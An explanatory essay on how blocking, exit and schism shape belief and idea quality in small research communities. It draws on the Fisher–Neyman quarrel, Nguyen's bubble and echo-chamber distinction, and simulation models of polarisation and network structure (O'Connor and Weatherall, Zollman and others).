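# How blocking, exits and schisms affect the quality of ideas in small research communities

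## What blocking, exit and schism are, and how idea quality is judged

Many research communities are small, and a specialty may consist of a few dozen people who read each other's drafts, referee each other's papers and compete for the same posts. When they disagree badly enough, some refuse to hear a critic, leave, or set up their own institutions. Disengagement means any lasting reduction in the exchange of evidence or argument between people or camps who disagree. A camp is a group of researchers who share a position and mostly deal with one another.

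In a well-known case from the 1930s, Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, two founders of modern statistics, worked on different floors of one building at University College London. In March 1935 Neyman read a paper to the Royal Statistical Society that "corrected" Fisher's analysis of a type of field experiment. A couple of months later, as Neyman remembered it, Fisher stopped at his office on the way to a meeting about Neyman's reappointment and demanded that he lecture from Fisher's textbook. Neyman refused. Fisher replied that he would oppose him "in all my capacities", and banged the door. At the meeting he tried to stop the reappointment and failed. *Fisher and Neyman after anger management?* (2014), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, takes Neyman's account from a biography of him. In a comment on the post, the secretary of the Fisher Memorial Trust says that the two were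 cordial until Neyman criticised his older colleague in public, and that Neyman was wrong on the point at issue.

A tie is a link along which evidence or argument passes between two researchers. Blocking removes a tie. One party cuts off the other's access or hearing through a personal block, a forum ban or exclusion from a venue. A vote against Neyman's reappointment would have been a drastic form of blocking. A milder form occurred in Fisher's lectures. The statistician F. N. David told Laird (1989), in *A Conversation with F. N. David*, that Fisher would not answer questions from a woman, so she got her questions to him by sitting next to visiting men and telling them what to ask. A broker is someone whose ties connect two camps that would otherwise be far apart. William Gosset of the Guinness brewery was a broker in London, and by David's account he got on with both Fisher and Fisher's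 old enemy Karl Pearson.

Exit means leaving an organisation or community instead of staying to argue. The economist Albert Hirschman used the term "voice" for the alternative, which is to complain or argue from within. MacTutor's *Egon Sharpe Pearson* records that Neyman left for Berkeley in 1938 but gives no reason for the move, so it is unclear how far the feud drove him out.

A schism removes a shared institution and leaves two camps with separate venues, funders or training. London had gone through one before Neyman arrived. When Karl Pearson retired in 1933, the university split his department against his wishes. Fisher got eugenics and, according to the University of Adelaide's *University College, London 1933-1943*, the editing of the *Annals of Eugenics* with it. Applied statistics went to Pearson's son Egon, Neyman's collaborator, who later took over his father's journal, *Biometrika*.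 PsychoTropical's *Fisher’s fixation and enduring legacy* describes the two groups taking tea at different times to avoid meeting, but this detail needs some caution because the article also places the retired Karl Pearson, instead of Egon, on the other floor.

Fisher kept writing about his opponents after the quarrel, but he and they no longer had the ordinary exchanges in which people tell each other they have been misread. Twenty years after the quarrel, Egon Pearson answered one of Fisher's attacks, complaining that Fisher criticised other people's work "through misapprehension of their views" (reprinted in *E.S. Pearson*, 2013).

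### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes not hearing opponents, which happens in an epistemic bubble, from not believing them, which happens in an echo chamber. People in an epistemic bubble do not hear opposing views because their network leaves those views out, often by accident. This can happen even when each source is good. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They would keep him up to date on opera and ballet, but he might not learn that his country was sliding into fascism.

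An echo chamber is a setting in which people may well hear opposing views but distrust their sources in advance. Nguyen adds that to belong, a person must accept certain core beliefs, including some that justify this distrust.

More exposure to outside views can cure a bubble but does little for an echo chamber. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.8 in her camp's theory, meaning she thinks it 80% likely to be true, and an outsider reports an experiment that went against it. If she is only in a bubble, she might think such a report three times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, her odds then fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a credence of about 0.57. In an echo chamber, her camp has taught her that this outsider would report a failure whatever the experiment showed. She therefore thinks the report equally likely whether or not the theory is true, and her credence stays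 at 0.8.

It may even rise. If the leaders of her camp predicted that outsiders would attack the theory, the attack confirms the prediction and gives her reason to trust those leaders more. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential preemption.

Her reasoning is sound, given what she believes about the source. Nguyen therefore thinks that members of an echo chamber can follow good epistemic practice and still go further astray, and that they are unlikely to notice. Distrust of outsiders is also sometimes right. An anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise was right to distrust most of the people around him. Researchers, too, have to ignore many sources, since nobody can check everything. The mistake is to discredit people because they are outsiders, regardless of how reliable they are.

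A block on its own creates something like a bubble. If it comes with a public explanation of why nobody should trust the blocked person, it pushes the community towards an echo chamber, and lifting the block later will not undo this effect.

Many writers use "bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, and *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) attributes inconsistent and sometimes incomparable findings to these loose definitions. Nguyen gives the example of James Nelson and James Webster, who found that liberals and conservatives visit the same media sites for comparable amounts of time. They took this as evidence against both bubbles and echo chambers, but it is evidence only against bubbles. Similarly, a count of who reads whom in a research field cannot show whether the readers believe any of what they read.

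### Why size matters

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible ties, so 20 people have 190. If they split into two groups of 10 with no contact, each group keeps 45 possible ties, and the 10 × 10 = 100 ties between the groups are lost. Smaller breaks remove far fewer ties.

| What happens in a group of 20 | Possible ties left | Possible ties lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two members break off contact | 189 | 1 |
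| One member leaves | 171 | 19 |
| Three members split from the other 17 | 139 | 51 |
| The group splits into 10 and 10 | 90 | 100 |

These figures are based on the assumption that every pair is equally likely to talk and every tie is equally useful, which isn't true of real people. They also leave out indirect routes. After a single block, evidence can still travel through any of 18 other people, as David's questions did, but after a complete split it can't get across until a broker connects the two groups. A split can also isolate the smaller group more. When three people split from 17, each of the three loses 17 of 19 ties, while each of the others loses three.

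An even split removes about half the ties in a group of 2,000, much as it does in a group of 20. But everyone in the larger field still has 999 colleagues, and one of them will know the statistics or the biology. Suppose only two people in the group of 20 have a skill the field needs. A random split into tens puts both in the same camp 9 times in 19, leaving nobody with that skill in the other. If only one person has the skill, one camp must go without it. Real splits are probably worse than random ones, since people with the same training tend to take the same side.

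The study of heredity went through something like this early in the twentieth century. Karl Pearson's school measured continuous traits such as height, while William Bateson's school followed Mendel. The two schools thought their findings incompatible until Fisher showed in 1918 that they fitted together. *Fisher vs. Pearson* (Bensman, 2010) quotes Fisher's verdict that the quarrel proved only that "Bateson did not know enough of mathematics, nor Pearson enough of biology". Fisher detested Pearson and was not a neutral judge, but his 1918 paper did need both skills, and it took someone other than Pearson or Bateson to supply them.

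In a small community, the people who argue about ideas also review, fund and hire one another, so their disputes quickly start to affect jobs. Neyman came up for reappointment within months of his paper. AI safety, the technical work meant to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm, is a present-day example of such a community. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that one research agenda had four full-time staff and that several others had between 10 and 50 each. The same funders appear in entry after entry, including the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Coefficient Giving also paid for the review. A researcher who falls out with one of these funders has few others to turn to.

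Homophily, the tendency of ties to join people who are alike, can be used to measure how far a community has already sorted itself. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measure it as the share of ties that join two authors of the same category. That share needs a baseline because it also depends on the sizes of the camps. If all 20 people in the example talk to each other and the camps are equal, 90 of the 190 ties, or 47%, fall inside a camp. With camps of 17 and three, the figure is 73%, even though everyone still talks to everyone else. To get a baseline, Roytburg and Miller shuffle the category labels at random many times and compare the real network with the shuffled ones.

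### What counts as idea quality

Whether a lost tie does harm depends on what one wants from a community's ideas. The most direct standard is accuracy, meaning how close people's credences come to the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between credence and outcome, where lower is better. Someone with credence 0.8 in a claim scores 0.04 if the claim turns out true and 0.64 if it turns out false. Scoring accuracy this way requires knowing the answer. The modeller knows it in a computer model, which is much of the appeal of bandit models, in which simulated researchers choose between options whose merit they don't know. A historian may know the answer once a dispute is over, but nobody knows it during the dispute.

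Speed of correction, the time between an error and its repair, is easier to observe. When the *Shallow review* came out, a reader from AE Studio, a company whose work it covered, commented that three outputs listed under the company's name had titles that a language model had apparently made up, and that a listed critique did not exist. The reader also supplied the real titles. This correction required someone who knew the work and could post on that page, so if the forum had banned this reader, the mistakes might have stayed up much longer. Speed can mislead, though, because a community that drops a true theory after one bad result is also fast.

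One can also count the range of ideas that people are actually testing, as the *Shallow review* does. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and by their own account mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Such a list will tend to omit ideas that a community has driven out, though one would especially want it to include them. The number of entries also depends on how the compilers divide up the field, and it doesn't show how unevenly people are spread across them. The review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, a way of breaking a language model's internal activity into readable parts, and three for causal abstractions, which match a network to a simpler causal model. More range is not always better, since some ideas should be abandoned.

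Replication tests whether a result holds when somebody else repeats the work, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on who repeats it. A camp that checks its own results with its own tools can reproduce its own mistakes. A rival who expected a different result but gets the same one provides much stronger support. A schism can therefore make each replication weaker evidence, even if the number of replications stays the same.

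An observer can test a separated group by checking whether it rediscovers results that others have already found, and how much later. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes the importance that the sociologist Robert Merton gave to multiple discoveries, in which several scientists find the same thing without access to each other's work. When groups disengage, two that reach a result separately provide better evidence for it than one group passing it around, but the community has done the same work twice.

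Citations and agreement are much easier to collect than any of these, but both are weak proxies. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship because citations are a noisy signal of how readers received a work, though co-authorship misses people who read and criticise each other but never write together. A schism can also inflate citations, since ten people who each cite the other nine produce 90 citations without persuading any outsiders.

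Agreement is a worse measure of idea quality, because splitting a group can raise it without anyone changing their mind or learning anything. If 20 people are evenly divided between two views, a pair drawn at random has a 47% chance of agreeing. If they split into two groups by opinion, every pair within each group agrees. Nguyen gives the example of a man who believes in the Paleo diet and picks his trusted peers because they believe in it too. He should give their agreement very little weight, even if each of them reached the view independently. Agreement that is not independent can still be evidence. Nguyen notes that most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but have good reasons for trusting the specialists who did.

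Separation may even help by some of these measures. David recalled that Karl Pearson disliked the methods his son Egon and Neyman were developing, so the two founded a journal, *Statistical Research Memoirs*, and published their ideas there. It stopped after two volumes, once Egon Pearson had charge of *Biometrika*. Their theory of hypothesis tests became "an integral part of every statistician's education", according to the statistician H. A. David, quoted by MacTutor. The theory might have done as well without its own journal, and there is no way to test that. But 20 years of separation also left Fisher attacking a version of the theory that Egon Pearson did not recognise. When does losing contact make a community less likely to reach the truth, and when does it protect ideas that the community would otherwise have dropped too early?

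## What happens in models when researchers ignore those who disagree

Modellers can answer part of this question by simulating the same community thousands of times with more or less distrust. Most of this work builds on a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted to scientific communities in 2007.

### The bandit model

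In one example, a group of doctors has two treatments for the same disease. Treatment A is established and known to work half the time. Treatment B is new, and the doctors don't know whether it works with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is small. In fact, B is better. This is called a "two-armed bandit" problem, after a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different rates.

Each doctor starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 give B to a fixed number of patients, and the rest give A. They share their results, and everyone updates their credence by Bayes' rule. Each success with B multiplies a doctor's odds that B is better by (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε), and each failure divides them by the same number. If B works 60% of the time, that number is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Seven successes and three failures therefore multiply the odds by 1.5⁴,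 or about 5.

Everyone already knows how often A works, so only results from B can change anyone's mind. If a run of bad luck pushes every doctor's credence below 0.5, they all go back to A, get no more results from B, and never discover their mistake. Otherwise their credences climb towards 1. Simulations always end in one of these two ways, usually with the community settling on the truth. Disagreement doesn't last, because everyone sees the same results and gives them the same weight.

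### Adding distrust

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes only how much the simulated researchers trust each other's results. They still receive everybody's results, but they trust a result less if it comes from someone whose credence is far from their own. This is closer to Nguyen's echo chamber than to his bubble, since everyone hears the other side. The rationale is that a scientist can't observe a colleague's reliability directly and can only compare the colleague's conclusions with her own, so someone who has reached very different conclusions seems unreliable to her.

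Bayes' rule in its usual form applies to evidence that one is sure of. For evidence that may not be real, O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) · P_f(E) + P_i(H | not-E) · P_f(not-E)

Here H is the claim that B is better, and E is the result that a colleague reports. The subscripts i and f mark the listener's initial and final credences. P_i(H | E) is the credence she would reach by Bayes' rule if she were sure of the result, and P_i(H | not-E) is the one she would reach if she were sure that it had not happened. Jeffrey's rule averages the two, weighted by how far she believes the report. That belief, P_f(E), depends on who is reporting:

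P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) · (1 − P_i(E))

The distance d is the gap between the two people's credences in B, and the multiplier m sets how quickly distrust grows with distance. P_i(E) is how likely the listener thought such a result was before anyone reported it. The term min(1, d·m) is the smaller of d·m and 1. When the two people agree exactly, d is 0 and the listener is certain of the report. Once d·m reaches 1, P_f(E) equals P_i(E), so the report has no effect on her.

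Suppose a believer has a credence of 0.6 in treatment B and a sceptic has 0.3, and B works 60% of the time. The believer tries B on ten patients and reports seven successes. She trusts her own data, so her credence rises to 0.88. If the sceptic fully trusted the report, her credence would rise to 0.68. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, trust falls as beliefs diverge, at a rate set by a parameter m. With m = 2, the sceptic's credence rises only to 0.45.

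The gap is 0.3, so d·m = 0.6. The sceptic had given exactly seven successes a 9.4% chance, so her credence that this result occurred is 1 − 0.6 × 0.906, or about 0.46. Her credence in B should be 0.68 if it occurred and 0.26 if it didn't. Jeffrey's rule then gives her a new credence in B of 0.68 × 0.46 + 0.26 × 0.54, or about 0.45.

The two formulas combine into something simpler. Until d·m reaches 1, the listener goes a fraction 1 − d·m of the way that Bayes' rule would have taken her. In this case the fraction is 0.4. The same calculation for sceptics with other starting points shows how sharply their paths separate after a single report:

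| Sceptic's credence before | After, with full trust | After, with m = 2 | Gap to the believer (now at 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

With m = 2, researchers stop influencing each other when their credences differ by 0.5 or more. The sceptic who began at 0.3 is now 0.43 away from the believer, farther than before, although both moved in the same direction. If the believer again gets seven successes in ten, this sceptic's credence will rise to 0.503, just enough to make her try B herself. The sceptic who began at 0.2 is now at least 0.5 away. With full trust she would have started testing B after this first result, but now the believer's findings won't change her view unless bad luck lowers the believer's own credence. In a larger group, somebody with a view between theirs might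 still influence her.

### How often communities split

O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The groups had 2 to 20 members, B succeeded between 50.1% and 80% of the time, each researcher made 1 to 100 trials a round, and m ranged from 0 to 3. Across all settings, 50% of runs ended in stable polarisation, 40% in true consensus and 10% in false consensus. In a polarised run, some researchers were more than 99% sure that B was better, while the rest preferred A and held beliefs too different from theirs to learn from them.

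O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the choice of settings. A community can't stay split for ever if m is 1 or less, so more runs with low values of m would have lowered the 50%. A run also counts as polarised if a single researcher holds out against 19 others. That may be one reason larger groups polarised slightly more often, since they are more likely to contain a holdout.

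As distrust (m) rose, more runs polarised, and a larger share of the researchers in those runs ended up preferring the worse treatment, A. Only researchers who believed in B produced evidence about it, so those who preferred A ignored the colleagues who could have corrected them. Making B much better than A helped somewhat, because strong results raised researchers' confidence in B before distrust set in. With enough distrust, almost every community still split.

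With milder distrust (m = 1), everyone eventually agreed, but in the comparison that O'Connor and Weatherall report, this took two or three times as long on average as with no distrust. They also tried other curves for how trust falls with distance between beliefs. Communities polarised permanently only if evidence had no positive effect beyond some distance. If evidence kept even a little positive influence at every distance, the community eventually agreed, though this could take so long that it hardly differed in practice from permanent polarisation.

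In this model, a personal block sets influence to zero however close two researchers' beliefs are, so the harm it does depends on when it happens. A researcher who blocks someone whose data she still partly believes loses evidence at once. Blocking someone she already disbelieves completely has no immediate effect on her credence, but if the block is permanent, she can't start listening again even if colleagues with intermediate views later bring her beliefs close enough to that person's.

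O'Connor and Weatherall's real example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Allen Steere, the rheumatologist who first identified Lyme disease in the 1970s, came to think that doctors were diagnosing it too freely and giving antibiotics to patients who didn't need them. Most physicians agree with him and cite randomised trials in which long courses of antibiotics did no good. A minority of "Lyme-literate" doctors cite their own patients and animal studies in which the infection survived treatment. Each side can read the other's work, and both apparently want to help the same patients. But the majority regard the Lyme-literate doctors as quacks, and those doctors suspect their opponents of serving industry. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group should review the evidence, since people on both sides might trust someone whose views are closer to their own. In the model, this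 would work only if the reviewers' credences were close enough to those of both camps to influence them, and with m = 2, no credence is close enough to both 0 and 1.

The dispute resembles the model, but the resemblance doesn't show that the split happened because people distrusted those whose beliefs were further from their own. The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give clinical experience compared with a trial, and the model has only one kind of evidence.

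### Whether such distrust is reasonable

O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that their rule is defensible, not that it is rational. For example, if an uncle who believes in healing crystals also says he has documents proving that a politician murdered dozens of journalists, we should trust the documents less. They add that a modeller could always make Bayes' rule give the same numbers by choosing suitable assumptions about when a colleague would report a result. This second defence is weak, because the same method would justify many other rules.

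*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives a stricter account of rational distrust. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability τ that a report came from the experiment its source describes, and 1 − τ that it came from some other process. She should update on a mixture of the two. She should also raise τ if the report is more likely under the described experiment, and lower it if the report is more likely under the other process. For example, a work acquaintance is so unlikely to email asking for money that someone who receives such an email begins to suspect a scam.

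In Noor and Yang's account, what a source reports affects how much people trust it, whereas in the bandit model with distrust only the source's opinion does. A sceptic in the bandit model discounts an opponent's unremarkable and astonishing results by the same fraction. She also discounts an opponent's failures with B as heavily as successes, even though the failures support her own side. Few real partisans treat evidence so evenly. Someone who readily accepted an opponent's admissions of failure but doubted the opponent's successes would presumably be harder to win over than anyone in these simulations.

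### When evidence backfires

In a harsher version, O'Connor and Weatherall let d·m rise above 1. The listener then thinks a result less likely than she did before because this person reported it, which they call "anti-updating". The sceptic in the table who moved from 0.2 to 0.27 is now 0.61 away from the believer, who reports another seven successes in ten. Full trust would raise the sceptic's credence to 0.65, but with anti-updating she concludes that the result did not happen, and her credence falls to 0.23.

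Evidential preemption can have the same effect as anti-updating, but it requires a leader to warn followers in advance about what outsiders will say, whereas anti-updating happens whenever opinions are far enough apart. O'Connor and Weatherall compare anti-updating to a finding by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky that conservatives became more sceptical about climate change after learning of the scientific consensus.

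The two camps now drive each other apart, and sceptics end up below 0.01 instead of stopping at moderate doubt. Polarisation becomes slightly more frequent, and more researchers usually end up with the false belief, although a few small communities do a little better. The change most harms researchers who would eventually have been persuaded by their own results or by moderate colleagues. Their reaction against the most convinced believers outweighs the good evidence they get from everyone else.

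### Distrust that spreads to other questions

People who disagree about one question often end up disagreeing about unrelated ones too. Weatherall and O'Connor reproduced this in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) by giving each simulated researcher two separate bandit problems and making trust depend on their beliefs about both. If two researchers' credences differ by *a* on one problem and *b* on the other, the distance between them is *d* = √(*a*² + *b*²).

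Suppose two people are certain of opposite views on whether vaccines are dangerous (credences of 1 and 0) but nearly agree about genetically modified crops (0.6 and 0.5). The distance between their beliefs is √(1² + 0.1²), or just over 1, so with m = 1 each ignores the other's data on crops completely. If trust depended only on their beliefs about crops, each would give the other's data 90% of its full effect.

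When a community started out evenly split, with each half certain of a different answer to the first problem, a later split over a second problem tended to follow the same line. The correlation between the two beliefs was always higher than in simulations that kept the problems separate. It was a matter of chance which camp got the second answer right. Beliefs also aligned when everyone started with random views on both problems, and when there were three problems. When distrust was very high, communities could break into four camps, one for each combination of answers to two problems.

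Each additional question also makes a permanent split easier. With one question, m has to exceed 1, because two people can be at most 1 apart. With two questions, the greatest distance is √2, so m only has to exceed about 0.71, and with three it only has to exceed about 0.58. True beliefs became rarer as distrust grew, except at low levels of distrust, where they became slightly more common because slower learning kept communities from settling too early.

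In the version with an existing split, nobody changes their mind about the first question, so their answer works like a fixed label. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that this label could also represent a political party. It could equally represent a research school or an employer. If members of one camp agree on five unrelated questions, this doesn't show that the five answers have a common basis or that each member has weighed all five.

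The result depends on how people combine what they know about each other. If they based their trust on whichever belief they shared most closely, discussing more topics would bring them together, since they could find something to agree on. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge this and don't claim that people follow the rule in their model. But they cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which people were less willing to trust someone with a good record on a task if they thought that person's politics differed from their own, which counts against the idea that agreeing on one topic is enough for trust.

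A split can also start without distrust. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor simulated scientists who accepted all the data they received but gained something from acting like their neighbours. In some networks, this also produced lasting disagreement. So when two camps use different methods, an observer can't tell from this alone whether they disbelieve each other or want to fit in with their colleagues.

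### Opinions that average

Bounded-confidence models, an older family, leave out experiments. In these models, people influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. In the best-known version, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, each person adopts the average of their own opinion and all others within a fixed distance of it. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models from statistical physics, calls this distance the confidence bound.

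Five people start with opinions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a confidence bound of 0.2. After one round they are at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and after six rounds all five are at 0.5. If the person at 0.5 leaves before the first round, the other four move to 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 in that round and stay there. The person at 0.5 never changed position, but linked the two pairs by influencing both. When a moderate leaves a small community, the others can split into two camps even if they are as tolerant as before.

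Groups are generally more likely to reach consensus when the confidence bound is wider, meaning that people take account of more distant opinions, but a slight widening sometimes leaves a group more divided. The outcome also depends on whether people completely ignore opinions outside the bound. In *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2021), people give less weight to dissimilar opinions but never ignore them, and they always end up agreeing, provided that everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through other people.

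In these models no opinion is truer than another, so consensus doesn't mean the group has succeeded. Hegselmann and Krause later added a true value that could pull people's opinions towards it. According to O'Connor and Weatherall, they found that if everyone felt even a slight pull, everyone eventually reached the truth. The bandit model gives less reason for hope because a researcher who gives up on B no longer gets any evidence about it from her own work. Which model better describes a dispute depends on whether the people who are wrong still run experiments that could show they are wrong.

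It is reassuring that models with very different details can produce polarisation. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) compares three models in which trust or influence depends on similarity or judged reliability, and all three produce it. There is less evidence that real people behave like the simulated ones. Zollman describes a laboratory experiment in which everyone interacted with everyone, and the model that fitted the data shared some but not all features of bounded confidence.

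### Fragmented fields

Sociology and psychology have more rival schools than physics, and many people think they also progress more slowly. Fragmentation could slow progress, slow progress could leave a field fragmented, or something else could cause both. In *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015) used a model related to the bounded-confidence model to separate these possibilities.

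The model scatters 100 simulated scientists over a unit square with the truth at its centre. A scientist's position is her current answer to a research question, and the direction and speed of her movement represent her approach. Three forces affect her path. The truth pulls her towards it, more strongly the farther away she is. She also adjusts her approach towards the average approach of the scientists within an interaction radius R. Finally, random noise, such as measurement error, shifts her path.

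When the radius R was 0.15 or more, the scientists almost always formed a single group close to the truth within 2,000 steps. With a smaller radius they formed separate clusters, many of them far from it. Averaging helped because scientists who started out in different directions slowed each other down, and the truth could pull a slower group in closer. Noise, in the form of small random changes of direction, also helped by letting clusters drift into each other and merge, especially when the radius was small.

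To find out whether fragmentation slowed progress or the reverse, Balietti and colleagues then set the starting conditions themselves. They sorted the scientists into 1 to 15 clusters, all equally far from the truth, and measured how long it took for 75% of them to come within 0.05 of it. The scientists took longer when there were more clusters. This effect was strong when the radius R was 0.03 and weak when it was 0.3. Varying the initial distance from the truth instead made almost no difference to how fragmented the field was later. They estimated that 92% of the radius's effect on progress came through fragmentation, or about 70% excluding the large radii at which nearly everyone agrees anyway.

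A single cluster was not always best. With a small radius, it took longer for every scientist to reach the truth from one cluster than from two to five. Noise pushed a few scientists out of the cluster, and with no other cluster nearby, they stayed isolated for a very long time. A second cluster can at least take in scientists who have drifted away from the first.

The finding that progress does not affect fragmentation is weaker than it sounds. The radius in these simulations is fixed, so scientists cannot become less tolerant after years of failure or more tolerant after a success, a limit that Balietti and colleagues mention. Their clusters also all start at the same distance from the truth, so they tested only what happens when a whole field is ahead or behind. Their experiment could not have detected splits caused by uneven progress, as in the bandit example above, where the gap opened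 because the believer learned faster than the sceptic.

Their central result, that fragmentation slows progress, also relies on the generous assumption that every scientist is drawn toward the truth, and more strongly the more wrong she is. In a real field, a scientist who is badly wrong may get no sign of it.

### When the data are bad, unequal or different

Everybody in O'Connor and Weatherall's model reports honestly and experiments equally well, so a researcher who ignores a colleague always discards good data. Their finding that distrust is harmful depends heavily on these assumptions, as they acknowledge. They mention the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results. Scientists who trusted it as much as they trusted everyone else would have been worse off.

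The effect of distrust depends on what triggers it. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) models doctors who stop listening to sources whose results look implausible to them, which largely protects them from a company that inflates its figures. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest doubting sources whose results keep differing statistically from most other people's, a rule that would be harder to follow but perhaps safer. Under this rule, people would doubt a company that exaggerates but would usually still trust an honest researcher with an unpopular theory, as long as her data looked like everyone else's.

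Suppressing dissent in general tends to make a community less likely to reach the truth, even when some of the dissent is dishonest. Coates (2024), in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, simulated journals whose reviewers reject evidence against their own preferred theory. Ten scientists chose between treatments that worked 50% and 51% of the time, and a paper stayed unpublished only if every reviewer considered it dissenting. These communities usually reached the truth less often than those whose journals picked papers at random, and the presence of a single biased researcher did not reverse this. When the communities that suppressed dissent did reach the truth, they reached it faster.

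When members occasionally tried the treatment they thought worse, every community reached the truth with random publication, but not every community did with hostile reviewers, because a surprising result from such a test rarely got into print. In Coates's simulations, if reviewers waited long enough before they began to reject dissent, communities reached the truth as often as with random publication, and sooner. But reviewers in a real dispute can't see how many rounds have passed, and a community that has settled early on the wrong theory may feel just as ready to close the question as one that has settled on the right one.

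Honest researchers also differ in skill. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a model by Jeffrey Barrett and colleagues in which people could test the world themselves or consult others, and learned from experience which choice worked better. These communities often did much better than they had at their random starting points. Ignoring somebody with a poor record can help everyone, but researchers in a small field that tests few of its claims may not have much of a record to judge each other by.

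Finally, honest and equally skilled researchers may be looking at different things, as Pearson's and Bateson's schools were. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated this in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, using two old theories of combustion. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something and should lose mass, while the oxygen theory says it takes something up and should gain mass. In the simulation, burning substances gained mass. Eight researchers measured the change in mass and eight measured the uptake of gas, for which both theories initially predicted the same value.

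Nobody in this model distrusts anyone. But when the two groups told each other only what each theory predicted, those measuring gas came to favour phlogiston and those measuring mass came to favour oxygen. The gas researchers did not learn from these predictions that their colleagues' measurements counted against phlogiston. When the groups also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both favoured oxygen. This worked because the group with the decisive measurements was right, but the most confident group in a real dispute may be wrong.

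## When less contact leads a community to better answers

In most of the simulations above, communities went wrong because their members believed too little of what others reported. They can also go wrong when everybody hears and believes everything, because a single run of unlucky results then reaches the whole community at once. Zollman showed this in 2007 with the bandit model.

Zollman compared networks of three to ten researchers. Some were complete networks, where everyone shares results with everyone else, and others were cycles, where each researcher shares only with two neighbours. Treatment B worked 50.1% of the time and treatment A 50%, so they were very hard to tell apart. The complete networks settled faster, but the cycles were more likely to settle on B. When Zollman tested every possible network of six researchers, those with more ties again tended to learn faster and make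 more mistakes. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) calls the greater accuracy of sparse networks the Zollman effect.

Suppose six doctors all have a credence of 0.6 in treatment B, which works 60% of the time, and each gives it to ten patients. Five of them see five successes and five failures, which leaves their odds unchanged. The sixth sees only two successes. A result that bad happens about once in 80 tries.

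In a complete network, everyone's credence falls to 0.12, so they all go back to A and nobody gets another result from B. In a cycle, only the unlucky doctor and her two neighbours see her bad results. The three doctors on the far side stay at 0.6 and keep using B. If six in ten of their patients recover from then on, the two neighbours return to B after three more rounds, and the unlucky doctor returns after five.

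The missing ties have a cost even here. In a complete network, a run of good luck would also have reached everyone at once.

### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman thought the cycle would do better whatever the gap between the two treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues reran his simulations across a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that the advantage often disappeared. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the advantage was under two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5% and above.

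A short calculation shows why. Results count against B if fewer than half of the trials succeed. The table gives the chance of this in one round, for one researcher and for ten who all try B and pool their results.

| B's success rate | Chance that one researcher's results count against B | Chance that ten researchers' pooled results do | Advantage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 42% | Largest of the three |
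| 51% | 25% | 2% | Under 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | Less than one in a million | None |

When B is clearly better, the pooled results almost never mislead anyone, so limiting contact does little to stop misleading results from spreading. Larger groups and larger batches of data shrink the advantage of less contact for the same reason. With 100 researchers and a B that worked 50.1% of the time, researchers found the truth in 99.12% of runs on complete networks and 100% on cycles. Complete networks needed 20 rounds on average, and cycles needed 1,977.

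Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse, so their objection is mainly about time and relevance. Nobody knows which settings match which real field, and the effect requires a small community, small samples and two theories that perform almost equally well. Some specialties fit this description. But these communities also have the least evidence, so advising them to share less of it is odd.

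### How well the ulcer case fits

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers. Since the nineteenth century, some doctors had blamed stomach acid and others bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, but his staining method was poor at detecting spiral bacteria. In the usual account, his study stopped research on bacteria for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall described the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease, in 1983. Zollman suggested that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if Palmer's study had persuaded fewer people.

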